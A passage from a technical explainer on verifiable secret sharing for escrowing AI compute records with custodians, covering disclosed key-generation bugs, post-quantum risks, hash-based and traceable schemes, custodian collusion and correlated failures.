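Besides Binance's library, the bugs affected Clover Network's threshold-crypto, Keep Network's keep-ecdsa, ZenGo X's curv, and the versions of tss-lib that Swingby and THORChain maintained. The tss-lib fix, merged on 17 December 2021, reduces every number modulo q and then rejects zeros and duplicates. By 20 December, every project except Clover, which had not replied, had patched its code. Binance and Swingby each needed a second patch to correct an error that followed the first patch.

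### A polynomial of the wrong degree

About two years later, Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) disclosed a flaw in ten projects' implementations of the simple DKG. The software did not check how many commitments each dealer posted, so a single participant could use a higher-degree polynomial and raise the threshold for everyone.

Suppose the auditor adds x⁵ to its polynomial, making it 6 + 10x + 2x² + x⁵, and posts six commitments instead of three. Its shares pass the check because each recipient multiplies however many commitments it finds. The joint public key is still 13, but the joint polynomial now has degree five, so recovering the private key takes six shares, and only five exist. The custodians hold the shares 4, 6, 9, 7 and 2. The private key is 7, but custodians 1, 2 and 3 would compute 3, and all five together would compute 6.

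Signatures under such a key fail, and Trail of Bits warns that the software may blame honest participants. If the custodians notice during setup, they can start again. Most methods for transferring an existing key to a new group also rely on Feldman's scheme, and the danger there is greater. Trail of Bits found no vulnerable transfer software, but notes that an attack on a transfer could permanently lock up any funds the key controlled. If the key approved updates on AI chips, the chips could never accept another one, and chips whose rules expire would eventually lock down. Custodians should therefore make test signatures with several different groups of three before they erase their old shares.

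The repair is to compare the number of commitments with the threshold and stop if they differ. Trail of Bits came across the problem while auditing Chainflip, whose code already did this. The ten projects that did not were:

- seven based on FROST: its reference implementation, the Zcash Foundation's version, Penumbra's, Frost-Dalek, Toposware's ICE-FROST, Trust Machines' WSTS and FROST-BIP340;
- three based on the older GG18 and GG20 protocols, from ZenGo X, Safeheron and LatticeX.

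Chelsea Komlo, who co-wrote the FROST specification, maintained the reference implementation. The specification leaves out key generation, except for an appendix on using a trusted dealer.

Trail of Bits told the maintainers about the fault on 3 January 2024. Safeheron released a patch the next day, according to Max's *Security Analysis of DKG Threshold Raising Vulnerability* on the company's site. Seven of the ten maintainers acknowledged the first message, and four of those had fixed the fault or planned to. Trust Machines merged its fix on 1 October 2024, more than seven months after the public disclosure.

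## What happens if the cryptography is broken

Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes are fully secure only if nobody can compute discrete logarithms in a well-chosen group. A large quantum computer could compute them, and an ordinary computer might, using an algorithm that nobody has published yet. Feldman's commitments would then reveal the secret, although recipients could still detect a false share. Pedersen's would still hide the secret, but a cheater could make a false share that passes verification.

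### How each scheme fails

In the small example, the dealer in Feldman's scheme posts 13, 8 and 16. Anyone who can compute base-2 logarithms modulo 23 can turn these into 7, 3 and 4, the coefficients of the dealer's polynomial. The 7 is the secret, and the three coefficients give every custodian's share.

False shares still fail the check, because the first regulator's share s must satisfy 2^s = 13 and only s = 7 does. A cheat who can compute logarithms will therefore find the true share, not a false one that passes.

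Pedersen's first commitment was 8, which the dealer computed as 2^7 × 3^5. An attacker who can compute logarithms learns that 3 = 2^8 and that 8 = 2^3. This gives one equation for the secret s and the random number b:

s + 8b = 3 (mod 11).

The equation has eleven solutions, one for each possible secret, so the attacker learns nothing about s. Each of the other commitments also gives one equation in two unknowns.

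The check on shares has the same slack. If h = g^d, the commitments fix only the sum s(i) + d × u(i) for custodian i, not the two numbers separately. A custodian who knows d can therefore replace its share s(i) with any s′ by changing its second number to

u′ = u(i) + (s(i) − s′)/d (mod q).

The first regulator holds 7 and 1. To submit 9 as its share, it computes u′ = 1 + (7 − 9)/8 = 9. The check gives 2^9 × 3^9 = 16, the same as for the genuine pair, so the others accept it. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 then recover 1 instead of 7. Recovering b as well would not reveal the false share, because they would get 3, and 2^1 × 3^3 = 8 matches the first commitment. The regulator can shift the secret by any amount, as it could in plain Shamir sharing.

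Schoenmakers' publicly verifiable scheme uses Feldman's commitments and fails in the same way. Its proofs that two values have the same exponent still work, because they depend on the hash and not on the difficulty of finding the exponent.

| | Secret | False share at recovery | Proof of possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman | Anyone with the commitments can compute it | Fails the check | Anyone can pass |
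| Pedersen | The commitments still hide it | Can pass the check | A custodian can pass without its share |
| Schoenmakers' PVSS | Anyone with the commitments can compute it | Fails the check | Anyone can pass |

A single attacker could also compute the custodians' joint private key, 7, from their public key, 13, and then decrypt every segment of the log or sign an update for the chips. Signatures that rely on discrete logarithms would no longer be evidence, because a custodian accused of signing a false share could say that someone forged the signature.

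### Records that outlast their protection

A commitment has to stay binding only until the custodians recover the record, but it has to hide the record for as long as anyone would want to read it. Suppose the developer hands over its log in 2027, the custodians recover a segment in 2030, and someone learns to compute discrete logarithms in 2035. With Pedersen's scheme, the break comes too late to change what the custodians recovered, but with Feldman's, anyone who copied the public board in 2027 can then compute all 113,000 segment keys.

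Attackers can collect encrypted data long before they can decrypt it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already do this.

An attacker with the segment keys still needs the ciphertext, which is not on the board. If each custodian keeps a full encrypted copy, any one of them could read the whole log after a break. A custodian with only a coded fragment could remove the encryption but would get only a third of the data, mixed together. If the ciphertext never leaves a sealed store in the data centre, outsiders have nothing to decrypt. A developer that uses Feldman's scheme therefore has a second reason to keep the ciphertext off the internet.

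Pedersen's scheme can also expose the secret, because the dealer has to send the shares to the custodians. If the dealer uses connections protected by elliptic curves, an eavesdropper who recorded three of the five transfers can decrypt them after the break and recover the secret, even though the commitments would still hide it. The shares and second numbers for the whole log come to about 7 MB per custodian, so a courier could carry them on a memory card instead.

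Custodians can protect Pedersen's scheme against later false shares by committing to their shares a second time, before the cryptography is broken. Each custodian hashes its two numbers together with a long random number and posts the result. At recovery, it has to submit a pair that matches both this hash and the dealer's commitments.

Suppose the first regulator posts a hash of its pair, 7 and 1, in 2028. If someone breaks the cryptography in 2029, the regulator can work out that 9 and 9 would pass Pedersen's check, but that pair doesn't match the hash. It could have hashed a false pair in 2028, but it couldn't have known then which false pairs would pass, though in this small example it had a one in eleven chance of guessing correctly. Posting the hashes requires no proof, and they take up 3.6 MB per custodian.

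The custodians would have to post new hashes after every refresh, since their shares change. They should also keep their own copies of the board, because after a break someone could forge a board dated 2028 with different hashes and valid-looking signatures.

If a break exposes a secret protected by Feldman's commitments, committing again cannot make it secret again, because nobody can recall the copies of the old commitments. The custodians could re-encrypt the log under new keys and destroy the old ciphertext, but anyone who had already copied the old ciphertext could still read it. Hashes first posted after the break are also useless, because a custodian could by then hash a false pair that passes the check. Whoever finds such an attack may keep it secret, so the custodians should post their hashes on the day of the handover rather than wait for a warning.

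### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some current cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies, which included the NSA and the White House cyber office, saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But that day the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move.

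Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and data encrypted ten years ago is as exposed as data encrypted today. The companies wrote that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods, and both now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

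Neither the companies nor the agencies named an algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether any VSS scheme is affected. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said that his company had been briefed, gave advice that covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", according to Tsai. Software for Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes usually uses elliptic curves. But Prince did not describe the weakness, and it may not affect discrete logarithms.

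A log handed over in 2027 might have to stay confidential into the 2040s. Schemes that don't depend on discrete logarithms already exist, so a designer can use one without knowing whether computing discrete logarithms will become practical by then.

### Checking shares with hashes alone

Feldman's and Pedersen's checks multiply commitments together, which hashes don't allow. Baghery (2023), in *Π*, gives a general method that works with any commitment, including a hash. It appeared at the PKC cryptography conference in 2025. The hash-based version adds a random polynomial r to the dealer's polynomial f and works as follows:

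1. The dealer computes the shares s(i) = f(i) and the masks r(i), and posts the hash C(i) = H(s(i), r(i)) for each custodian.
2. It hashes all of these together to get a challenge c.
3. It posts the coefficients of z(x) = r(x) + c × f(x) and sends each custodian its share privately.
4. Custodian i first checks that z has no more than k coefficients. It then computes z(i) − c × s(i), which should equal its mask, and checks that hashing its share with this number gives C(i).

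Let f(x) = 7 + 3x + 4x² as before, let r(x) = 2 + 5x + x², and suppose the challenge is 3. Working modulo 11, z(x) = 1 + 3x + 2x². The first regulator, whose share is 7, computes z(2) = 15 = 4 and subtracts 3 × 7 to get 5. This equals its mask, r(2) = 16 = 5, so the hash of 7 and 5 matches the one on the board. If its share were 9, it would get 10, and the hash of 9 and 10 would not match.

The method catches a dishonest dealer because the dealer has to post the hashes before it knows the challenge c. To give the auditor 9 instead of 6, the dealer would have to hash the 9 with a false mask m such that m + 9c = r(4) + 6c. This requires m = 5 − 3c, so the dealer would have to guess c. Its chance of guessing correctly is one in eleven here and practically zero with 256-bit numbers.

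The polynomial z reveals nothing about f by itself, because r masks f. But two colluding custodians who guess the secret can work out all of f, compute a third custodian's share and mask, and test the guess against the posted hash. This attack doesn't matter for random segment keys. For a compute total, the dealer must include another random number in each hash and send that number to the custodian along with the share.

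Baghery assumes that most custodians are honest, that messages arrive on time, and that the parties have private channels and a public board. The security proof also treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are random. Real hash functions only approximate this. The proof covers attackers with quantum computers, as long as they can't reverse the hash or find two inputs with the same output.

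Hashing is much faster than computing powers of g. Baghery compared the schemes on one core of a laptop with an Intel i9 processor, using 256-bit numbers and unoptimised code:

| Custodians (about half needed for recovery) | Pedersen: dealing / checking one share | Hash-based Π: dealing / checking one share |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75 ms / 11 ms | 1.7 ms / 0.10 ms |
| 128 | 303 ms / 99 ms | 11 ms / 0.33 ms |
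| 2,048 | 6.5 s / 2.3 s | 1.8 s / 4.8 ms |

The dealer has to post 1.5 KB of data instead of 0.5 KB when there are 32 custodians. With five custodians and a threshold of three, it would post five hashes and three coefficients per key. That comes to about 29 MB for the whole log, compared with 11 MB for Feldman's commitments.

Losing the ability to multiply commitments is a larger drawback. The custodians could no longer check the sum of several data centres' totals by combining the commitments each site had posted, or derive new commitments from the old ones after a refresh. Hash-based VSS therefore suits segment keys, which the custodians only need to store and recover, better than totals they have to add up. Baghery also writes that hash-based VSS can offer neither Pedersen's absolute secrecy nor checks by outsiders.

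### Batches and fewer rounds

A dealer with thousands of keys can cover many of them with one proof. *PiVer* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2026) reports that with more than 100 secrets, its hash-based batch version of Π takes the dealer less than 3% longer than plain Shamir sharing, which has no checks. Dealing 100 secrets took 27.6 ms in the batch version, 26.9 ms in plain sharing, and 83 ms with a separate proof for each secret. For a single secret, the proof more than doubled the dealer's time. The tests used 256 parties, far more than a group of five, with security against 127 dishonest ones, and ran on one core of a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip.

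Most of the time in that test goes into evaluating polynomials at 256 points. Five custodians require much less of this work, so the proof's relative overhead may be higher than 3%. Dealing all 113,000 keys to them should still take seconds at most.

The same work includes "packing", which puts several secrets into one polynomial. This raises the polynomial's degree, so recovery takes more shares. With five custodians, packing two keys together would raise the threshold from three shares to four if two custodians were still to learn nothing. Two dishonest custodians could then block recovery, so batches without packing would be better.

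Π needs one round of messages if everyone is honest, but up to three if custodians complain. *On Round-Optimal Computational VSS* (Baghery, Ghaedi Bardeh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the three to two, the minimum for schemes of this kind. In a test with 256 parties and security against 127 of them, its dealer was more than 120,000 times faster, and each party more than 50 times faster, than in a hash-based two-round scheme from 2011. With only five custodians, the dealer of compute records would hardly notice the speedup. Saving a round is more useful if each round means waiting a day for five institutions to reply.

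### Can custodians rely on lattices?

Hashes can replace the commitments, but the dealer still has to encrypt the shares it sends. The usual post-quantum choice is ML-KEM, a NIST standard for agreeing on keys. ML-DSA is the companion standard for signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

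In late November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on a class of lattice problems that includes those behind the two standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI describe these papers as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

The attack needs a quantum computer and exploits the algebraic structure that makes module lattices efficient. Its running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. This is far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected, so the attack is faster than older ones when n is extremely large. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add more components for greater security. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers,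 estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need fewer operations and are already impractical.

Anthropic reported no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which have no such algebraic shortcuts. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. It expects the new attack to improve soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will threaten the standardized systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since it describes an earlier attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that no production system used.

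Ryan advises organisations that use the standards to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement is more likely to cause a leak than the attack is. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A developer could follow the last recommendation by encrypting each share twice, once with ML-KEM and once with a system that doesn't use lattices, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both.

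PVSS depends more heavily on public-key encryption, because the encrypted shares stay on the board. *A Generic Framework for Practical Lattice-Based Non-interactive Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Abdolmaleki, Clark and colleagues, 2025) relies on lattices throughout, so a good enough attack on them could threaten both secrecy and the checks. *Practical Post-Quantum Secure Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Kate, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses lattices to encrypt the shares and hashes to commit to them. An attack on lattices alone would reveal the shares but leave the hash commitments binding.

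With 1,024 recipients, the scheme by Kate and colleagues takes 692 ms to share a secret and 128 ms to verify it, and the dealer sends 4 MB. If the amount of data is proportional to the number of recipients, five custodians would need about 20 KB per key, or 2.3 GB for the log. Schoenmakers' scheme would need 51 MB for the same log.

Kate and colleagues also describe a version with Pedersen's commitments, which lets anyone combine several dealers' contributions. If a quantum computer broke the cryptography, this version would keep old secrets private but could no longer prevent cheating. They call this "long-lasting security". The version would suit data centres that report totals every two weeks, because their commitments only have to stay binding until the custodians have checked the sum, while the individual figures may stay sensitive for years.

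### Sharing without hardness assumptions

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson described a form of VSS that no amount of computing power can break. The dealer gives the custodians overlapping information to compare with one another, rather than posting commitments.

The dealer hides the secret in a symmetric polynomial F(x, y), meaning that F(x, y) = F(y, x). Custodian i receives the one-variable polynomial F(x, i), whose value at x = 0 is the custodian's ordinary share. Because F is symmetric, custodian i's polynomial at j must equal custodian j's polynomial at i.

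To extend the small example, let

F(x, y) = 7 + 3(x + y) + 4(x² + y²) + 3xy + (x²y + xy²) + 2x²y² (mod 11).

| Custodian | Polynomial received | Value at 0 (share) | Value at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cloud provider | 3 + 7x + 7x² | 3 | 0 |
| 2, first regulator | 7 + 2x + 3x² | 7 | 8 |
| 3, second regulator | 8 + 10x + 3x² | 8 | 8 |
| 4, auditor | 6 + 9x + 7x² | 6 | 0 |
| 5, international body | 1 + 10x + 4x² | 1 | 6 |

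The shares are the same as in the earlier examples. To check the dealer, the auditor evaluates its own polynomial at 1, 2, 3 and 5 and gets 0, 8, 8 and 6, which match the other four custodians' values at 4. If the dealer had given the auditor 9 + 9x + 7x², the auditor would get 3, 0, 0 and 9, and none of these would match.

A dealer could choose a false polynomial more carefully, but two different parabolas agree at no more than two points, so the false one would still conflict with at least two of the other four custodians. Any three honest custodians whose polynomials agree determine all of F, and a fourth whose polynomial agrees with all three must hold the right one.

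Two colluding custodians learn nothing new from the values that custodians exchange, since each could already compute them from its own polynomial. F has six independent coefficients, but the colluders' two polynomials provide only five independent equations, so all eleven possible secrets remain equally likely.

When two custodians disagree, one of them may be lying, or the dealer may have cheated. Both announce the conflict, and the dealer posts the correct value. If a custodian's polynomial doesn't fit that value, the custodian objects, and the dealer must post that custodian's entire polynomial for the others to compare with their own. If too many custodians object, the group excludes the dealer. As with ordinary complaints, every polynomial the dealer posts gives potential colluders another share.

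The scheme needs a larger honest majority because the custodians have no commitments to test shares against at recovery. They must use spare shares to correct false ones, so five custodians with a threshold of three can tolerate only one cheat. In general, if the threshold is one more than the number of cheats, fewer than a third of the custodians may be dishonest. Rabin and Ben-Or's authentication tags reduce the requirement to a simple majority but add a negligible chance of error.

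For 113,000 keys, the dealer would send each custodian about 11 MB, and the comparisons would take about 72 MB in total. But the private channels also need absolute secrecy, so the parties would have to deliver the shares by hand or meet beforehand to exchange random pads as long as the messages.

That effort would be largely wasted on segment keys, because anyone who breaks the AES cipher can read the log without them. Anthropic found a new attack on AES in its July work, but only on a version with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Absolute secrecy makes more sense for the 30 MB tally of operations per chip, which the dealer can split into shares without encrypting it first.

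### NIST's call for threshold schemes

No standard yet specifies which of these schemes custodians should use. NIST published the final version of its call for multi-party threshold schemes in January 2026. The call gathers reference material, including specifications, open-source code and test results, but a submission doesn't become a standard. Teams had to present a preview first, and NIST reports receiving 26, 10 and 24 write-ups in the three rounds.

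PiVer, a first-round VSS entry, combines Π with its batched and two-round versions. It was entered in the category for "gadgets", or building blocks for other schemes. In their slides, *PiVer*, Baghery, Atapoor and colleagues (2026) say that some other teams, including ones working on lattices, have already adopted it. The software is at an early stage. Atapoor and colleagues explain in their preview that their tests run all the parties on one machine and that the code assumes reliable transmission. They plan to test it on unreliable networks later.

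Three other entries, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, cover threshold signing with ML-DSA, which could replace the Schnorr signatures that custodians would make with a joint key. Approvers who each sign chip updates with their own key don't have to wait for a threshold scheme and can switch to ordinary ML-DSA signatures once the chips' trusted processors can verify them. The approvers have to install that capability before anyone can forge the old signatures.

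## False entries, collusion and custodians who are not independent

None of these sharing schemes checks whether the secret is true. Suppose a data centre used 7 units of computing but the developer enters 2. The developer draws the polynomial 2 + 3x + 4x² and posts the commitments 2^2 = 4, 2^3 = 8 and 2^4 = 16. The five custodians receive the shares 9, 2, 3, 1 and 7. The cloud provider, whose share is 9, computes 2^9 = 6 and 4 × 8 × 16 = 6, both modulo 23, and accepts the share because the two values match. The other four shares pass too. Years later, custodians 1, 2 and 3 compute 3 × 9 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11, and so recover the false entry.

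In the meantime the custodians pass every possession test and can prove to a court that nobody has changed the number since the handover, even though the number is wrong. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the commitments lock in the number the developer entered, whether or not it matches what the chips did.

The developer could understate the "mchen" job's 96,000 hours, falsely label the job as safety research, or leave it out of the log. Detecting any of these requires evidence from outside the log.

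### Tying entries to the chips

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chips | How many operations each chip performed | What the operations were for | Trusted hardware with every chip |
| Chip inventory | The most a site could have computed | What the chips did | Inspectors at every site |
| Network taps | That stored data match what crossed the cables | Whether the claimed program produced the data | Guards for the cables and devices |
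| Re-running sampled work | That the claimed program gives the recorded results | Jobs outside the sample | A sealed facility that both sides accept |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same, without revealing the work | Jobs that nobody submits for proof | Far more computing |

Counters are the most direct evidence of how much compute was used. The trusted processors that Petrie and Aarne propose would keep such a count, but a rival government would have to trust the processors' manufacturer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats every chip that the relying country did not make as untrusted, even after an inspection. Counters would confirm that the "mchen" job ran for 96,000 hours, but would not show whether it was safety research.

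Inspectors can take an inventory of chips without trusting the chips' electronics. If a site's log accounts for 20 million of a possible 33.6 million GPU-hours and the developer says the chips were otherwise idle, inspectors can compare that claim with the site's electricity use. The main weakness of this approach is that the developer may have undeclared chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to count the chips in small data centres as well as large ones.

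Taps and re-running work best together. *A system overview* proposes making each tap from several very simple devices from different supply chains, which would hash the same traffic and check one another's hashes. A sealed facility would then re-run a sample of the work to check whether it produces the results that were hashed. Switching off a tap would leave an obvious gap in the series of hashes, so a cheat would have to make the devices produce convincing false ones. The design also relies on guards, inspections and sensors for hidden radio or sound signals. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as an option for when they become practical.

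None of this is ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have verified. *A system overview* aims for a system that operators could add to existing chips within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%. These are design goals in a working draft that experts have been asked to check for mistakes. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are also years away.

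According to the same draft, verifying only a model's total training computation, or the split between training and serving customers, would probably not prevent covert development. The draft therefore calls for evidence that identifies every pass through a model. A limit on capabilities research, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, has a similar difficulty because it depends on how the developer labels each job.

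### Lying before the questions are known

Committing to records early is still useful without any of this equipment. A developer that can rewrite its log can wait for an investigator's question and then invent an answer. If it must post commitments every two weeks, it has to write any false entries before it knows what an investigator will ask. Those entries must also fit the rest of the log. To relabel the "mchen" job as safety research, for example, it would have to invent a suitable dataset, training script and parent job within two weeks. If an employee later leaks the true figures, the commitment proves what the developer claimed and when.

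*A system overview* points out that false outputs from the monitoring devices would also have to withstand future zero-knowledge proofs. The same applies to a false log if the developer must keep the underlying data.

Early commitment works best against unplanned cover-ups, such as when a model causes harm and its developer then wants to understate the size of the training run. A company that already plans to break a limit can enter false figures from the first day.

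### Collusion that leaves no trace

The threshold protects the developer only while fewer than three custodians work together. If the two regulators and the auditor secretly pool their shares, they can read any record whose ciphertext they can reach. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues explain in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024) that the dealer then cannot detect this, let alone prove it, unless it can listen in on the colluders.

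Recovering a secret doesn't use up or alter the shares. Afterwards, each of the three custodians still holds a valid share and passes its possession test, and the public board is unchanged. Custodians can ignore a rule that requires them to post a request before opening a record.

The colluders could use multi-party computation to find out whether a training run exceeded a limit, without showing one another their shares or learning anything else. Each could then truthfully deny having seen the key, the record or anyone else's share.

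Colluding custodians can also make someone else look guilty. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) notes that anyone with enough shares to recover the secret can compute all the others. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 3, 7 and 8, so they can compute the auditor's share as 3 − 3 × 7 + 3 × 8 = 6. If that share is then offered for sale, the auditor is the obvious suspect. A developer that secretly kept its polynomial could frame the auditor in the same way.

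### Tracing shares that custodians sell

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a buyer who advertises online for shares and pays $100 for each. To protect sellers, the buyer accepts shares in a disguised form that the buyer's software can still use. Under ordinary secret sharing, a seller takes no risk, because the owner of the secret could have produced the same disguised data and so cannot prove who supplied it.

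Traceable secret sharing adds a procedure for identifying a seller from the buyer's software and the disguised shares, and another for a judge to test the evidence. Even a dealer who conspires with all the other custodians must be unable to produce valid evidence against an honest one. Goyal and colleagues achieve this by giving each share two parts. The dealer doesn't know one part, so it cannot fake a complete share, and it uses the other part for tracing.

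The construction requires a threshold of at least four, which rules out a three-of-five threshold. The length of each share also grows with the square of the secret's length. A share of a 256-bit key would take about 8 KB, so each custodian would store roughly 0.9 GB for the 113,000 segment keys instead of 3.6 MB.

*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) reduces the shares to twice the length of the secret. Its version of Shamir's scheme gives each custodian a random position on the curve instead of a number from 1 to 5. Suppose the cloud provider's position is 6 and the auditor's is 9. On the usual polynomial, 7 + 3x + 4x² modulo 11, their shares are 4 and 6. The two custodians sell a program that contains both shares, accepts a third from the buyer and returns the secret.

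An investigator who gets hold of the program can feed it invented shares:

- At position 1, a share of 0 produces 9 and a share of 1 produces 1. The weight of a share at this position is therefore 1 − 9 = −8, or 3 modulo 11.
- At position 2, a share of 0 produces 10 and a share of 1 produces 8. The weight is 8 − 10 = −2, or 9.

The inverses of these weights are 4 and 5. For any position x, the inverse of the weight is (x − 6)(x − 9)/(6 × 9), which equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 at the two sellers' positions. The investigator doesn't know the 6 and the 9 yet, but can find them from the only parabola that takes the values 1, 4 and 5 at positions 0, 1 and 2. That parabola is 1 + 4x + 10x², which is zero only at 6 and 9. A list of who holds which position then identifies the sellers as the cloud provider and the auditor. The investigator can do this without learning the developer's secret.

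Traceable sharing works only while the sellers are too few to recover the secret. Boneh and colleagues state that tracing is impossible once the sellers reach the threshold, because they can recover the secret and sell that instead. A recovered key carries no trace of who recovered it. Traceable sharing could therefore discourage one or two of the five custodians from selling their shares, but it does nothing to stop three from meeting in private to recover the key.

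Combining it with VSS creates another problem. The investigator's test depends on false shares, since the true share at position 1 is 3, not 0 or 1. If the dealer has published Feldman's commitments, the sellers' program can check each share and reject the false ones. Baghery and colleagues raise this objection and add that a program could destroy itself after one use, so no one could query it again.

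*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build programs that defeat the tracing in all the earlier schemes. It proposes stricter definitions, along with constructions that meet them. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier questions.

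Baghery and colleagues take a different approach that does work with Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes. Each custodian adds a secret number of its own to its share and publishes a commitment to that number. The dealer and the other custodians never learn the number, so they cannot fake that custodian's complete share. For the segment keys, this adds 3.6 MB per custodian. The approach is meant to deter custodians from selling their shares, because buyers would insist on complete shares, which identify the seller. Buyers may insist on this if they must show the share to software that checks it. But a foreign agency that only wants to read the log may accept a share without the secret number, since it can check the rest against Feldman's commitments.

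### Paying custodians to inform on each other

Dziembowski and colleagues address collusion by three or more custodians. In their scheme, recovering the secret requires a huge number of hashes, which one machine can compute quickly but a group computing jointly on hidden inputs cannot. As a result, at least one colluder can always obtain proof of the collusion and take it to a judge. The custodians pay deposits in advance, and a proven colluder loses its deposit, so each colluder has to worry that another will inform first.

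The threat that one colluder will inform on the others depends on their distrust of one another. If a single organisation controls three shares, there is nobody to inform on it, and three agencies of one government may be almost as unlikely to inform on each other. The scheme would put more pressure on two rival regulators who make a private deal, but a deposit would still have to be very large to matter to a state.

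*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about how the colluders communicate. In its simplest mechanism, the first party to prove that it knows the secret earns a reward, and the others all pay a penalty. With a threshold of three out of five, this deters collusion if at most one custodian is malicious and the rest follow their own interests. If two are malicious, a third can join them and claim the reward, and the two innocent custodians pay the penalty.

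Innocent custodians are at risk because any three of the five can recover the secret, and proof that it was recovered doesn't show which three did it. Gong and colleagues solve this by allowing fewer groups to recover the secret. Seven custodians, for example, can form 35 groups of three, but the rule can permit just seven of those groups, chosen so that every pair of custodians belongs to exactly one. If two colluders come forward, the third can then be identified. The drawback is that three absent custodians can be enough to block recovery, whereas under an ordinary three-of-seven rule it takes five. In this example, the mechanism also stops deterring collusion if even one custodian is malicious, though innocent custodians remain safe from penalties with up to two malicious custodians.

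### When custodians fail together

Custodians fail less often than a common cause might make them fail together. Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance of losing its share, independently of the others. The chance that three or more shares disappear is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

If there is also a 2% chance of an event that disables all five custodians, the total chance that the secret is unrecoverable rises to 2.1%, and the shared event accounts for about 95% of that. Adding custodians hardly helps. With seven custodians and a threshold of four, independent losses alone would make the secret unrecoverable only 0.02% of the time, but the total would still be 2.0%.

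A common cause can defeat the whole arrangement without affecting every custodian. If the first regulator and the auditor both store their shares with the cloud provider, one failure there destroys all three of their shares. A 5% risk of failure at the provider then means at least a 5% risk for the whole arrangement, more than 40 times the risk with independent custodians. A thief who breaks into the provider would also get enough shares to recover the secret.

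A designer can test for this by listing everything each custodian depends on and counting how many custodians share each item. With three of five, no item should appear more than twice, because three lost shares destroy the secret and three stolen ones expose it. The list should include at least these:

- **Software.** In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Different products don't guarantee different faults. The ten key-generation projects that failed to count a dealer's commitments came from many separate teams.
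- **Vendors.** Custodians who keep their shares in the same brand of security module all depend on its maker. *A system overview* considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own.
- **Legal compulsion.** Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must obey a valid order to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

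Legal compulsion is the hardest of these to avoid, because two custodians can switch to different software but cannot easily move to different countries. *A system overview* assumes that, in the worst case, a government and all its domestic companies act as one party. Under that assumption, if the cloud provider, the auditor and the first regulator are all American, the United States holds three of the five shares. It could read every record without asking the second regulator or the international body. It could also withhold its shares, leaving the others unable to recover anything. If the developer is American too, the foreign regulator gains very little.

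### Requiring both blocs to take part

Rival states might prefer a recovery rule that requires custodians from each side. Suppose each of two blocs appoints three custodians, and recovery takes two from each bloc. The dealer can set this up by splitting the secret into two parts that add up to it, and sharing each part within one bloc with a threshold of two out of three. If the secret is 7, the parts could be 4 and 3. Their Feldman commitments are 2^4 = 16 and 2^3 = 8, which multiply to 13 modulo 23. The commitment to the secret, 2^7, is also 13 modulo 23, so everyone can check that the two parts add up to the committed secret.

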